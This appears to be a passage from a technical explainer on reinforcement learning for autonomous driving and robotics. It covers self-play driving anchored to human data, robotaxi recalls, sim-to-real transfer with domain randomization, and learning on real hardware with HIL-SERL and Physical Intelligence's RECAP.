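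The 30-minute figure also leaves out some of the human data, because self-play started from the positions and destinations in 50,000 recorded scenes. With only ten scenes, the anchored policy caused collisions in 14% of tests. Positions and destinations are easier to collect than clean recordings of good driving, but they still come from real traffic.

### Larger anchors and more kinds of road user

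*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had already anchored self-play to a much larger model of human driving. Its reference model was trained on the full Waymo data set, about 52 days of driving. That model receives information about the whole scene, while each self-play car receives information only about its surroundings. Besides the KL penalty, the method can add a reward for actions that are likely under the reference model. The KL penalty contributed most of the benefit. With that penalty, the researchers could even remove the reward for reaching a destination.

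Plain PPO scored 0.710 for how closely its behaviour matched recorded human behaviour, where higher is better. PPO anchored to a simpler cloned policy scored 0.716, and SPACeR scored 0.741. This suggests that a strong anchor is worth having. But Cornelisse and colleagues found that a small anchor raised the score of their own plain self-play policy from 0.680 to 0.725, and that adding more human data didn't raise it further. They trained for 20 billion steps, compared with SPACeR's one billion, and also controlled pedestrians and cyclists by self-play, whereas SPACeR's main training runs replayed recorded ones. These differences make it hard to tell how much of each method's performance comes from its anchor.

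Matching human behaviour also differs from driving safely. In one of SPACeR's test scenes, the recorded driver turned into a car park and the simulated one went straight on. The simulated car stayed on the road but got a low score for following the map. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, SMART matched human behaviour best, scoring 0.755, but it caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes with replayed traffic, more than twice the rate of their anchored policy.

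Training can also include more varied road users without using human demonstrations. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, giving each group its own physics and rewards. The driving policy scored 67.5 on the official InterPlan test, compared with 54.2 for one trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On a larger set of InterPlan scenes, the gap was smaller, with scores of 70.1 and 66.7. Training with pedestrians who are also learning therefore seems to help most in difficult encounters. But the researchers warn that right-of-way conventions may not emerge if the reward doesn't represent them, and they haven't tested the policy on real roads.

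### Crashes and recalls on public roads

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, collided with a car that had approached slowly from the side in Las Vegas. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed down and steered right. But the other driver stopped to let the robotaxi pass. Nobody was hurt. Zoox updated its software and recalled 270 vehicles.

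NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" of the other vehicle's behaviour at speeds above 40 miles per hour. The other driver was more willing to yield than the software predicted, so the crash resembles the planners' trouble with cautious traffic in BehaviorBench. But the stated cause concerns prediction, which is often separate from planning. It doesn't identify a learned policy, let alone one trained by reinforcement learning.

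Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars would stop for a school bus but sometimes drive on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still extended. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes this behavior but doesn't attribute it to a learned policy. The company also mentions features designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. The cause could have been a learned policy, a hand-written rule or a conflict between the two.

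## How do robots trained in simulation work in the real world?

A walking robot rarely has to coordinate its movements with anyone else's, so its policy mostly has to handle physics. The real robot's weight, its motors and the floor all differ slightly from the simulated ones, which can be enough to make it fall. Engineers still train in simulation because a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking.

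### Training a four-legged robot to walk

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained ANYmal, a legged robot about the size of a medium dog, to walk, run and get up after a fall. Simulators and algorithms have changed since then, but the basic procedure is much the same.

Engineers first choose the observations, which must be quantities the real robot can measure or estimate. ANYmal's policy receives the direction of gravity, the height and velocity of the body, the angles and velocities of the joints, its own previous action, and the commanded speed and turning rate. It also receives joint readings from 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. These earlier readings were essential for learning to walk, probably because they show when a foot has touched the ground.

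The action is a target angle for each of the 12 joints. A fixed formula converts it into a torque, in newton-metres:

torque = 50 × (target − angle) − 0.1 × joint velocity

If a stationary joint is 0.2 radians from its target, the torque is 10 newton-metres. The torque grows with the distance, as if a spring connected the joint to its target. A leg pressing on the ground may never reach its target, and the policy can make it push harder by setting a more distant one. Setting targets instead of torques also helps at the start of training, because an untrained policy's targets keep the robot roughly standing, while random torques would often make it fall.

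Hwangbo and colleagues wrote the reward terms as costs. The main cost is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity. Others penalize effort, such as high torques and fast joint movements, and abrupt changes in the policy's output. If the body hits the ground, the episode ends with a cost of 1.

High penalties on effort can teach a robot to stand still, because standing takes little effort. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore multiplied every penalty except the one for the main task by a factor k, which started at 0.3. Each training iteration replaced k with k^0.997, so it reached 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot first learned to walk and then to walk efficiently.

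A modern simulator runs thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. Sabatini and colleagues, for example, used 8,192. Each robot receives random commands, and PPO trains the policy on their combined experience. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues used TRPO, PPO's predecessor, and simulated nine days of walking in about four hours on an ordinary desktop computer.

The researchers copied the trained network to the robot's onboard computer, which ran it 200 times per second. They did not train it any further on the robot, an approach called zero-shot transfer.

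### Where simulators go wrong

The *reality gap* consists of the differences between a simulator and the physical world that change how a policy performs. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, trace it to many separate causes. They sort these into four groups: dynamics (which includes contact), sensing, actuation, and system design (which includes communication delays). The table lists contact and delay separately because they have symptoms of their own:

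| Source | What simulators simplify or leave out | Symptom on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Exact masses, bending parts, wear, falling battery voltage | Movements overshoot or fall short, or lack force |
| Contact | Materials that deform, friction that varies with speed | Feet or fingers slip, and grasps become unstable |
| Sensing | Drift, lens distortion, noise that depends on light or motion | The robot misjudges its position or fails to recognize objects |
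| Actuation | Slow motor response, play in the gears, hidden filters and limits | Movements are jerky, unstable or imprecise near zero speed |
| Delay | Time lost in computing and communication, missing data | Corrections come too late, or the robot freezes |

Small delays matter when a robot moves fast. ANYmal's joints can turn at 12 radians per second. At that speed, a joint turns another 0.24 radians (14 degrees) during a 20-millisecond delay before a correction takes effect. A delay can also be hard to tell from a poor motor model, since either or both can make a leg shake.

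A policy may learn to exploit an error in the simulator, for example by having the robot step in a way that would make it slip on a real floor. Its score in simulation then rises while its performance in the real world gets worse.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the *performance gap*, the difference between a policy's expected returns in the two settings:

performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

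An inaccurate simulator can still produce a policy that works well on a real robot if the policy tolerates the simulator's errors. A small gap between performance in simulation and in the real world doesn't by itself show that a policy is good, because a robot that falls over immediately in both has a gap of zero.

### Making the simulator more accurate

*System identification* means adjusting the simulator's parameters until the simulated robot responds like the real one. Engineers send the same commands to both, record the resulting movements, and look for the parameters ξ that minimize the average squared difference:

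average of ‖s_sim(ξ) − s_real‖²

Here s is the robot's state at each moment. Fitting the parameters works only if some setting of them can reproduce the real movement. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI calibrated a simulated five-fingered hand. In their original simulation, the two outer joints of each finger bent by roughly the same amount. On the real hand, one bent before the other, as in a human finger. They had to add tendons and pulleys to the simulated hand before they could fit its parameters.

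ANYmal's motors were harder to model. Each joint combines an electric motor, gears and a spring with several layers of control software, and an earlier mathematical model needed nearly a hundred parameters. Hwangbo and colleagues replaced this part of the simulator with a *learned actuator model*:

1. They moved the real robot's legs in a walking-like pattern for less than four minutes, at varying speeds and with occasional pushes, and recorded over a million measurements.
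2. They trained a small network to predict each joint's torque from its recent velocities and its recent distances from the target.
3. They put this network into the simulator between the policy and the simulated joints.

A motor model trained on recorded movements predicted torque with an average error of 0.74 newton-metres on new data of the same kind, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumed ideal motors. On movements that the trained policies made, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74, presumably because these movements differed from the recorded ones.

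Of the policies compared, only the one trained with the learned actuator model could make the real robot walk. Policies trained with ideal motors, or with a mathematical model that Hwangbo and colleagues had tuned for more than a week, shook the robot's legs violently and couldn't take a step. The policy trained with the learned model walked for five minutes without a failure, in a test that included a separate part where people pushed the robot.

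Hwangbo and colleagues also compared the learned policy with the best hand-designed controller for the same robot, ANYmal, using the same random commands. The learned policy had an average speed error of 0.143 metres per second and used 78 watts of mechanical power, compared with 0.231 metres per second and 97 watts for the hand-designed controller. A second policy, trained for speed, reached 1.5 metres per second, breaking ANYmal's record of 1.2. A third policy got the robot up from all nine fallen positions in the test, after the researchers had relaxed a limit on joint speed.

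Each skill still needed its own policy and its own cost function, and tuning the cost function took about two days for walking and a week for getting up. The walking policy's height estimate assumed flat ground. Hwangbo and colleagues also found that policies whose networks used different nonlinear functions could perform equally well in simulation but very differently on the robot. They suspect that functions with unlimited output produce extreme commands in unfamiliar situations.

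If a simulator is roughly right, engineers can keep it and train a network to predict only its errors. In their survey, Aljalbout and colleagues call this a *learned residual model* and describe one that predicts the forces a standard aerodynamic model leaves out when a drone flies fast. They also list champion-level drone racing among the successes of both system identification and domain randomization. In 2023, a drone called Swift beat human champions at racing, but it had trained for one known course, so its victories don't show that it could have raced on an unfamiliar one.

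### Training for a range of conditions

Engineers can't measure every property of a robot exactly, and some properties change. *Domain randomization* varies the simulator's properties during training so that the policy works across a range of them. If ξ stands for these properties and p(ξ) for the distribution that the engineers choose, training maximizes the average return over all the simulated worlds:

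maximize E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Hwangbo and colleagues trained policies on 30 simulated versions of ANYmal, varying the masses of its parts by up to 15% and their centres of mass by up to 2 centimetres. They also added strong noise to the measured joint velocities. The policies kept working on the real robot for more than three months, despite changes including about 2 kilograms of added equipment and a joint drive with a spring three times as stiff. The tests on the robot compared motor models, so they don't show how much the randomization contributed.

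The choice of range affects what the robot learns. Suppose a robot has two gaits. The fast gait gets a reward of 10 when the floor's friction is at least 0.5, and 0 when it is lower because the robot falls. The slow gait always gets 6. If friction in training is uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 0.9, the fast gait works on two thirds of the floors and averages 6.7, so the robot learns to use it. If the range is 0.1 to 0.9, the fast gait works on only half the floors and averages 5, so the robot learns to use the slow one.

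The policy trained on the wider range earns 6 on a real floor with a friction of 0.8, where it could have earned 10. The policy trained on the narrower range falls on a floor with a friction of 0.4, even though its training included such floors. Training maximized the average reward, and the fast gait had the better average despite failing on a third of the floors.

A policy that could sense friction would use the fast gait on good floors and the slow one on the rest. Over the wider range it would average 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, more than either gait alone.

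### Inferring what the sensors don't measure

A robot usually has no friction sensor, but its feet slip more on a slippery floor, which affects its joint angles and body speed. A policy that receives a history of these readings can infer the friction. This is the same idea as the belief state of a POMDP, except that a network learns to summarize the history without computing exact probabilities.

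*Teacher-student training*, which driving researchers use to move from object lists to camera images as input, makes this easier to learn. For a walking robot, the teacher also receives friction, masses and other hidden properties that are available only in simulation. In place of these properties, the student receives a history of sensor readings and actions, and it learns to reproduce the teacher's actions as in DAgger. Only the student runs on the real robot.

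In a variant called *rapid motor adaptation*, one network compresses the hidden properties into a short list of numbers, and a second learns to estimate that list from the robot's history.

Unlike the teacher, the student starts with no information about how slippery the floor is, and at the first step it has no history to estimate this from. It therefore can't determine whether to copy the teacher's fast gait or its slow one. Starting slowly is safe, but a slow gait that never slips may not reveal how slippery the floor is. The teacher can't demonstrate how to find out, because it has this information from the start, just as the driving teachers that Yin and colleagues criticised had information about the hidden cyclist. Training the student partly to copy the teacher and partly to earn its own reward can help, and Aljalbout and colleagues describe a humanoid trained this way.

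Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, measured the benefit of inferring hidden properties on a real robot arm. The arm had to push a box to within 3 centimetres of a target. In simulation, the box's mass and friction varied. On the real robot, the researchers used three surfaces and four boxes, with five attempts on each combination. They trained every kind of policy three times with soft actor-critic. Some policies had a second network that summarized recent movements, and the researchers tried different ways of training it:

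| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | On the robot, with uneven boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization only | 93% | 69% | 32% |
| Infers exact mass and friction | 97% | 71% | 33% |
| Learns a summary that predicts the next movement | 99% | 78% | 48% |
| Learns a summary from the policy's own objective | 97% | 78% | 31% |

In the last column, the boxes' centres of mass varied too. The summary that predicted the next movement helped in both tests, while inferring the exact properties hardly helped. One possible reason is that different combinations of properties can have the same effect. The force needed to slide a box depends on its mass multiplied by its friction with the table, so a light box on a rough table can move like a heavy box on a smooth one. The policy doesn't have to distinguish between them if it has information about how the box will move.

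The 31% is an average over three training runs, one of which failed even in simulation. The best run with this method succeeded in 63% of attempts, more than any other policy in the test with uneven boxes.

The second network supplied only part of the information the policy lacked. In simulation with uneven boxes, a policy given the true properties succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 78% for one using the best learned summary and 68% for one trained with plain domain randomization.

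### OpenAI's robot hand

Akkaya and colleagues used domain randomization on a much larger scale to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Setting the ranges by hand had taken months of adjustment in an earlier project, so they developed *automatic domain randomization*, which widens them during training:

1. Start with a single simulated world, calibrated to the real hand.
2. Pick one property, such as friction, and fix it at the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw the others at random.
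3. Measure how well the policy does in several such worlds.
4. If the average is above a set threshold, extend that end of the range. If it is below a lower threshold, pull it back.
5. Repeat for other properties while PPO continues to train the policy.

So the policy faces harder conditions only when it can handle the current ones. In simulation, policies trained this way learned faster than those trained on any of four fixed ranges, and learning was slower with wider fixed ranges.

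The policy also had a memory because it was a recurrent network. Akkaya and colleagues argue that with enough variety in training, such a network can't memorize a solution for each world and instead learns to adapt while in use. The critic received exact positions and velocities from the simulator, while the actor received noisy measurements. The critic could rely on simulator data because the real hand uses only the actor.

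They measured transfer on a simpler task, turning a block to one random orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successful turns, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand:

| Ranges used in training | Average turns in simulation | Average turns on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
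| Automatic, after 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, after 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, longest and largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The policies in the first and third rows had the same training time and settings apart from the ranges. The policy with manually set ranges did slightly better in simulation, where it had the advantage of being tested on those same ranges, but much worse on the real hand. A team that chose by simulated score would have picked the wrong policy.

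Changes to the hardware also affected performance. A policy from OpenAI's earlier project averaged 18.8 turns on the real hand, but 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues retested it after modifying the set-up.

Domain randomization was just as important for vision. A network estimated the cube's orientation from camera images. When it was trained without varied lighting, colours and camera positions, its error was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. Training with that variation changed the errors to 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

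Training the cube policy took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, which simulated about 13,000 years of experience. Ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy only carried them out, by flipping the cube or turning its top face. The hand was inside a cage with three fixed cameras and a motion-capture system that tracked its fingertips. The cube either contained sensors that measured the rotation of its faces or had a corner cut from each centre sticker, so that the camera images showed how far each face had turned.

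### A humanoid that fetches bowls

*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies simulation training in a less controlled setting. A Unitree G1 humanoid has to walk up to a bowl in an unfamiliar room and pick it up, using one camera on its head and another on its wrist. The learned policy outputs a walking velocity, a body height, and targets for the waist, right arm and gripper. A separate controller, trained beforehand, handles balance and leg movements.

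Training had two stages. In the first, a scripted program collected 150,000 demonstrations in about as many simulated scenes, with varied textures, lighting and camera positions. The program knew the bowl's exact position and moved through fixed phases, such as reaching, closing the gripper and lifting. The policy then learned to copy the program's actions from camera images and measurements of the robot's posture. Its success rate in simulation rose from 40% with 5,000 demonstrations to 67% with 50,000, but did not improve further with 150,000.

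Rayyan and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the program's switch from walking to grasping, which depends on an internal counter that the policy can't observe. The cloned policy often reached for the bowl from too far away. DAgger wouldn't have solved this, because its corrections would have come from the same program and depended on the same counter.

The second stage therefore used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for lifting the bowl and 0 otherwise. The policy made a group of eight attempts from an identical starting point, which is easy in a simulator and practically impossible in a real room. Each attempt's advantage was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The group's average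 replaces the critic, and a clipped objective like PPO's then makes the successful actions more likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, the group provides no information, and the algorithm drops it.

| Test | Attempts | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full task, simulation | 100 | 67% | 83% |
| Full task, real robot | 30 | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| Grasping only, simulation | 100 | 75% | 79% |
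| Grasping only, real robot | 22 | 72.7% | 77.2% |

The real robot was tested in rooms that were new to it, and its training used no real-world data. It completed the full task in 22 of 30 attempts, up from 17, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger simulated test suggests that the improvement is real, and so does the change in behaviour, since the new policy kept walking until the bowl was within reach. But reinforcement learning needed a good starting policy. When it began from the one trained on 5,000 demonstrations, the success rate never rose above 42%.

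These results cover only bowls. A version that fetches objects by name reached 62% in simulation, and Rayyan and colleagues report that it was noticeably less robust on the real robot. Because the walking controller is fixed, the robot also can't learn to brace itself against a heavy load or widen its stance to reach further.

Small design choices affected the real robot far more than the simulated one. Replacing the network that processes the camera images cut the imitation policy's success from 67% to 42% in simulation, but from 56.7% to 0 out of 10 attempts on the real robot. Replacing relative joint targets with absolute ones had almost the same effect. The versions still ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real robot.

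*LocoManiLab* (2026) also tested three robot-control models both in simulation and on a real Unitree G1 robot. The tasks were opening a fridge, carrying a cup from a shelf to a desk, and handling boxes on a conveyor. XR-1 had the highest average success rate in both settings and led all three tasks on the real robot, with its clearest lead on the fridge. This suggests that simulation can help to pick the better model. However, the models learned from simulated demonstrations for the simulated tests and from 50 real demonstrations per task for the real tests, so the study doesn't show whether skills learned in simulation transfer to a real robot.

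### Why walking transfers more easily

Rayyan and colleagues give two reasons simulation became standard for walking before it did for handling objects. A walking robot mostly touches the world with its feet, and a blind walking policy needs only a few dozen measurements of the robot's own body. Handling objects involves many shapes and materials, and requires a simulator with a large variety of realistic objects and rooms. Aljalbout and colleagues add that simulators simplify contact, which matters most for tasks such as grasping, where a small error in friction or shape can make an object slip.

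Mistakes are also easier to correct in walking than in handling objects. If a foot slides a little, the next step can restore the robot's balance, whereas a dropped block ends the attempt.

All three robots performed worse in the real world than in simulation. ANYmal's top speed fell 5%, from 1.58 metres per second in simulation to 1.5 on the ground. OpenAI's best policy made 31% fewer block turns on the real hand, and the arm's success rate at pushing boxes fell from 93% to 69% with domain randomization alone. These losses are only roughly comparable because the robots and the measures of success differ.

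FetchMan complicates the explanation. When the humanoid started next to the bowl, its success rate was almost the same in simulation (79%) and reality (77.2%), so contact with the bowl caused little of the performance gap. Most of the gap appeared in the full task, where the robot also had to use camera images to find its way to the bowl. Walking doesn't transfer automatically either, since ANYmal couldn't take a step until its simulator had an accurate model of the motors. Hwangbo and colleagues could build that model from four minutes of data because the robot's 12 motors were identical and stayed the same from one floor to the next. A robot that handles household objects constantly encounters new shapes, weights and surfaces, which no single set of measurements covers.

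## How can a robot learn on real hardware?

A robot that learns on real hardware avoids the reality gap because it practises with real motors, surfaces and objects, but it gets far less practice than it would in simulation. One robot making 30-second attempts without pausing completes 2,880 a day. The desktop computer on which Hwangbo and colleagues trained ANYmal simulated walking at about 54 times real time, so it would complete about 155,000 such attempts a day.

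Some groups have collected large amounts of data anyway. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) cites QT-Opt, which learned to pick up objects by training on over 580,000 real grasps. At 2,880 grasps a day, one robot would need about 200 days to make that many.

### What an attempt costs

After each attempt, the plug has to go back on the table or the shirt back in the basket before the robot can try again. A simulator performs this *reset* instantly, but a real robot needs a scripted movement or a person. If the reset also takes 30 seconds, the daily total falls to 1,440 attempts.

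Xu, Springenberg and colleagues point out in *RL Token* (2026) that failures also wear out the machine. Exploration makes failures more likely. If one attempt in a thousand damages something, a robot making 2,880 attempts a day causes damage about three times a day. Engineers therefore put a conventional controller between the policy and the motors to limit how hard the robot can push.

The robot also needs a way to detect success. A simulator has the exact position of every object, but a real robot may have only camera images. Even a small error rate in judging those images can matter a lot early in training. If an untrained policy succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts and the detector wrongly accepts 5% of the failures, the robot will be rewarded for about seven attempts, five of which failed.

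### Learning from recordings alone

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains on a fixed set of recordings, so the robot doesn't have to make new attempts. Unlike behaviour cloning, it uses the recorded rewards to work out which actions were better. Like other forms of off-policy learning, it can overestimate the value of actions, and the robot can't correct these estimates by trying the actions.

Suppose a robot has to push a plug into a socket, with a reward of 1 for success, and can choose between three actions:

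| Action | Times recorded | True success rate | Network's estimate | Estimate minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push slowly | 99 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Push firmly | 24 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Twist while pushing | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The recordings contain no twisting, so the estimate of 0.95 is an extrapolation from other actions. A policy that takes the action with the highest estimate will twist every time and succeed in one attempt out of ten. If the robot could practise, it would soon fail a few times and lower the estimate.

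One remedy is to make the estimates conservative. The last column shows them after subtracting 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of recordings, and pushing firmly now has the highest value. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so practical methods can't count recordings this way. Conservative Q-Learning instead adds a term to the critic's training that lowers the estimates of actions in general and raises those of recorded ones. Conservative estimates can make the robot reject a better action because it has few recordings. With only eight recordings of pushing firmly, its value would fall to 0.52, and the robot would choose the slower and less reliable push.

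The other remedy keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, give the standard formula for the best policy under a penalty on departing from a reference policy. In terms of action values, it is

new probability ∝ recorded probability × e^(Q/β)

A smaller β lets the new policy depart further from the recorded behavior. People pushed firmly in about 20% of the recordings. The new policy does so 52% of the time with β = 0.1 and 83% of the time with β = 0.05. Twisting never appears in the recordings, so its probability stays at 0 however high its estimate is. But a network that imitates the data gives every action at least a tiny probability, so a very small β would remove this protection. Advantage-Weighted Regression approximates the formula by cloning recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher advantages.

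If twisting were in fact the best method, neither remedy would discover it. The robot would have to try it.

### HIL-SERL: practice with a human teacher

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined a few recordings with practice on real robot arms. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns each task in five steps:

1. A person steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images, usually with over 95% accuracy. It then supplies the reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
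2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises. When it gets stuck or is about to do something irreversible, the person takes over briefly with a 3D mouse.
4. An off-policy algorithm closely related to soft actor-critic trains the policy during practice. Half of each batch comes from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's experience in practice.
5. The person intervenes less and less as the policy improves.

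The table compares HIL-SERL with imitation learning. For the first five tasks, a version of DAgger trained the imitation policy on as many episodes as HIL-SERL used, with a similar number of corrections. For the last two, where corrections were impractical, the policy learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively.

| Task | HIL-SERL training | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
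|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel (two arms) | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | – | – |
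| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

HIL-SERL policies are faster than imitation policies because discounting makes earlier success worth more, while imitation training doesn't reward working faster than the teacher. The training times include the robot's scripted movements and planned stops. The paper's headline figure of 1 to 2.5 hours excludes the timing belt task.

A perfect score in 100 attempts is strong evidence that a policy works, but weaker evidence that it is reliable enough for a factory. A policy that fails 3% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one out of 20 such tests. At 2,880 attempts a day, it would fail about 86 times a day.

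Luo and colleagues also tested three of the tasks with less human help. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 100% of the time on flipping the object, 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard panel. Corrections seem to matter most when the robot must keep adjusting to what it sees and feels.

But corrections can also distort the critic's estimates. If the robot makes a mistake and a person then completes the task, the reward raises the critic's estimate of the mistake's value. Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions that end in success, especially early in training, because they cause overestimated values and unstable learning.

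Each policy performs one task in one workspace, and each new task requires training from scratch. The robots recovered when someone moved the motherboard or forced a gripper open, but Luo and colleagues reported these tests as examples, without success rates. They did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings, and they don't know whether the method extends to much longer tasks.

### π∗0.6: improving a general model from experience

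A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trains such models on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. Its model π∗0.6 then improves at a particular task by practising it. The method, RECAP, first fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of the task and then repeats four steps:

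1. Robots attempt the task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A value network trains on all the data collected so far. The reward is −1 per step, with a large penalty for failure, so the network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The value network supplies an advantage for each recorded action. If it predicts 100 remaining steps before a movement of ten steps and 80 afterwards, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of schedule.
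4. The VLA trains on every action, good or bad, with an extra text input that says whether its advantage was above a threshold. Human corrections always count as positive. In use, the robot always receives the "positive" label.

In the plug example, the average recorded success rate is 0.73. With a threshold of 0, firm pushes would get the positive label and slow ones the negative label, so asking for a positive action would make the robot push firmly. The model wouldn't learn to twist, because none of the recordings include twisting. RECAP is a form of offline learning that stays close to the data, but each round adds new attempts, which can reveal that an action was overrated.

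Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Practice more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and on the harder laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the harder laundry task, which was tested with a button-up shirt. One robot made espresso for 13 hours.

The robots practiced little compared with training in simulation. For T-shirts and shorts, each round consisted of 300 attempts on four robots without human corrections, and two rounds raised successes per hour by 50%. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections per round. Its successes per hour fell after the first round but were twice the starting level after the second. In a separate experiment, the starting policy often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds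 of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

RECAP still depends on people to label attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. It also explores very little, relying on randomness in the policy's movements and on human corrections. This works when the model can already do a task reasonably well, but the robot is unlikely to find a completely different way to fold a shirt.

### Newer results and outside tests

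Retraining a whole VLA takes a lot of computation. *RL Token*, published by Physical Intelligence in March 2026, needs less because it freezes the VLA and trains a small actor and critic on top of it. The actor receives a compressed summary of the VLA's internal signals, along with the movement the VLA proposes. Training penalizes the squared distance between the actor's movement and the proposal, and sometimes hides the proposal so that the actor doesn't simply copy it. On a difficult screw-insertion task, success rose from 20% to 65%. Across four tasks, a few minutes to a few hours of practice made the hardest phases up to three times as fast.

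A month later the company released a general model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) claims that it performs as well as models fine-tuned for single tasks. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the comparison was with π∗0.6 on laundry, espresso and box tasks. So far, the comparison comes only from the company. If others confirm it, a robot may not need a separate specialized model for every task.

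There is also little independent evidence for π∗0.6. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports that the official code and trained models were unavailable at the time of submission. The paper adapts an open-source reproduction to a different robot, but tests only the step that trains on labelled advantages, without the repeated rounds of practice. The reproduction and the paper's own method used different data, and the paper does not conclude which is better. RLinf, the group behind the reproduction, has also reimplemented *RL Token*, including a peg-insertion example.

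HIL-SERL has had more outside use. In *ReF-HIL*, a group at Tsinghua University, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), ran it on their own robot arm as a baseline for a new method. To counter the misleading effect of rescues, the new method lowers the value of up to ten actions before each human intervention. It also learns which actions resemble those people took in similar situations. The policy can follow the critic's estimates for these actions. For other actions, a penalty that grows with distance from this set replaces the estimate, so the policy won't choose one because the critic overrated it. On five tasks, the method reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes of active training, with final success rates of 91.7% to 100%. The group reports that it learned more efficiently than HIL-SERL overall, though researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a rival's.

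Other work tries to reduce the human effort or the amount the robot has to learn. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses vision-language models to generate the reward during practice. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL and its successors for using reinforcement learning for the whole task instead of dividing it into stages, and for not explicitly handling changes in the camera images.

### Why a robot can't simply keep learning

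A robot that can practice on real hardware could in principle keep learning throughout its working life and adapt as its joints wear. One obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task damages old skills. This can happen because all the skills share the same weights, unless training still includes the old data.

The network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk with PPO and changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change, then got worse with each new floor. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode.

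By then, most of the network's units had become dormant. A common type of unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. If the weights shift so that the sum is negative for every input, the output and the gradient are always 0, so ordinary training can't revive the unit. Dormant units explain only part of plasticity loss, and *AltNet* (2025) says its precise cause remains unknown.

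Short training runs may end before this happens. The arm in *ReF-HIL* receives ten commands per second, so it would need 83 hours to reach 3 million steps, far longer than any of the HIL-SERL runs. A robot that learned continuously would reach that number in three and a half days. The comparison is rough, because the algorithms differ and off-policy methods often make many more updates per step.

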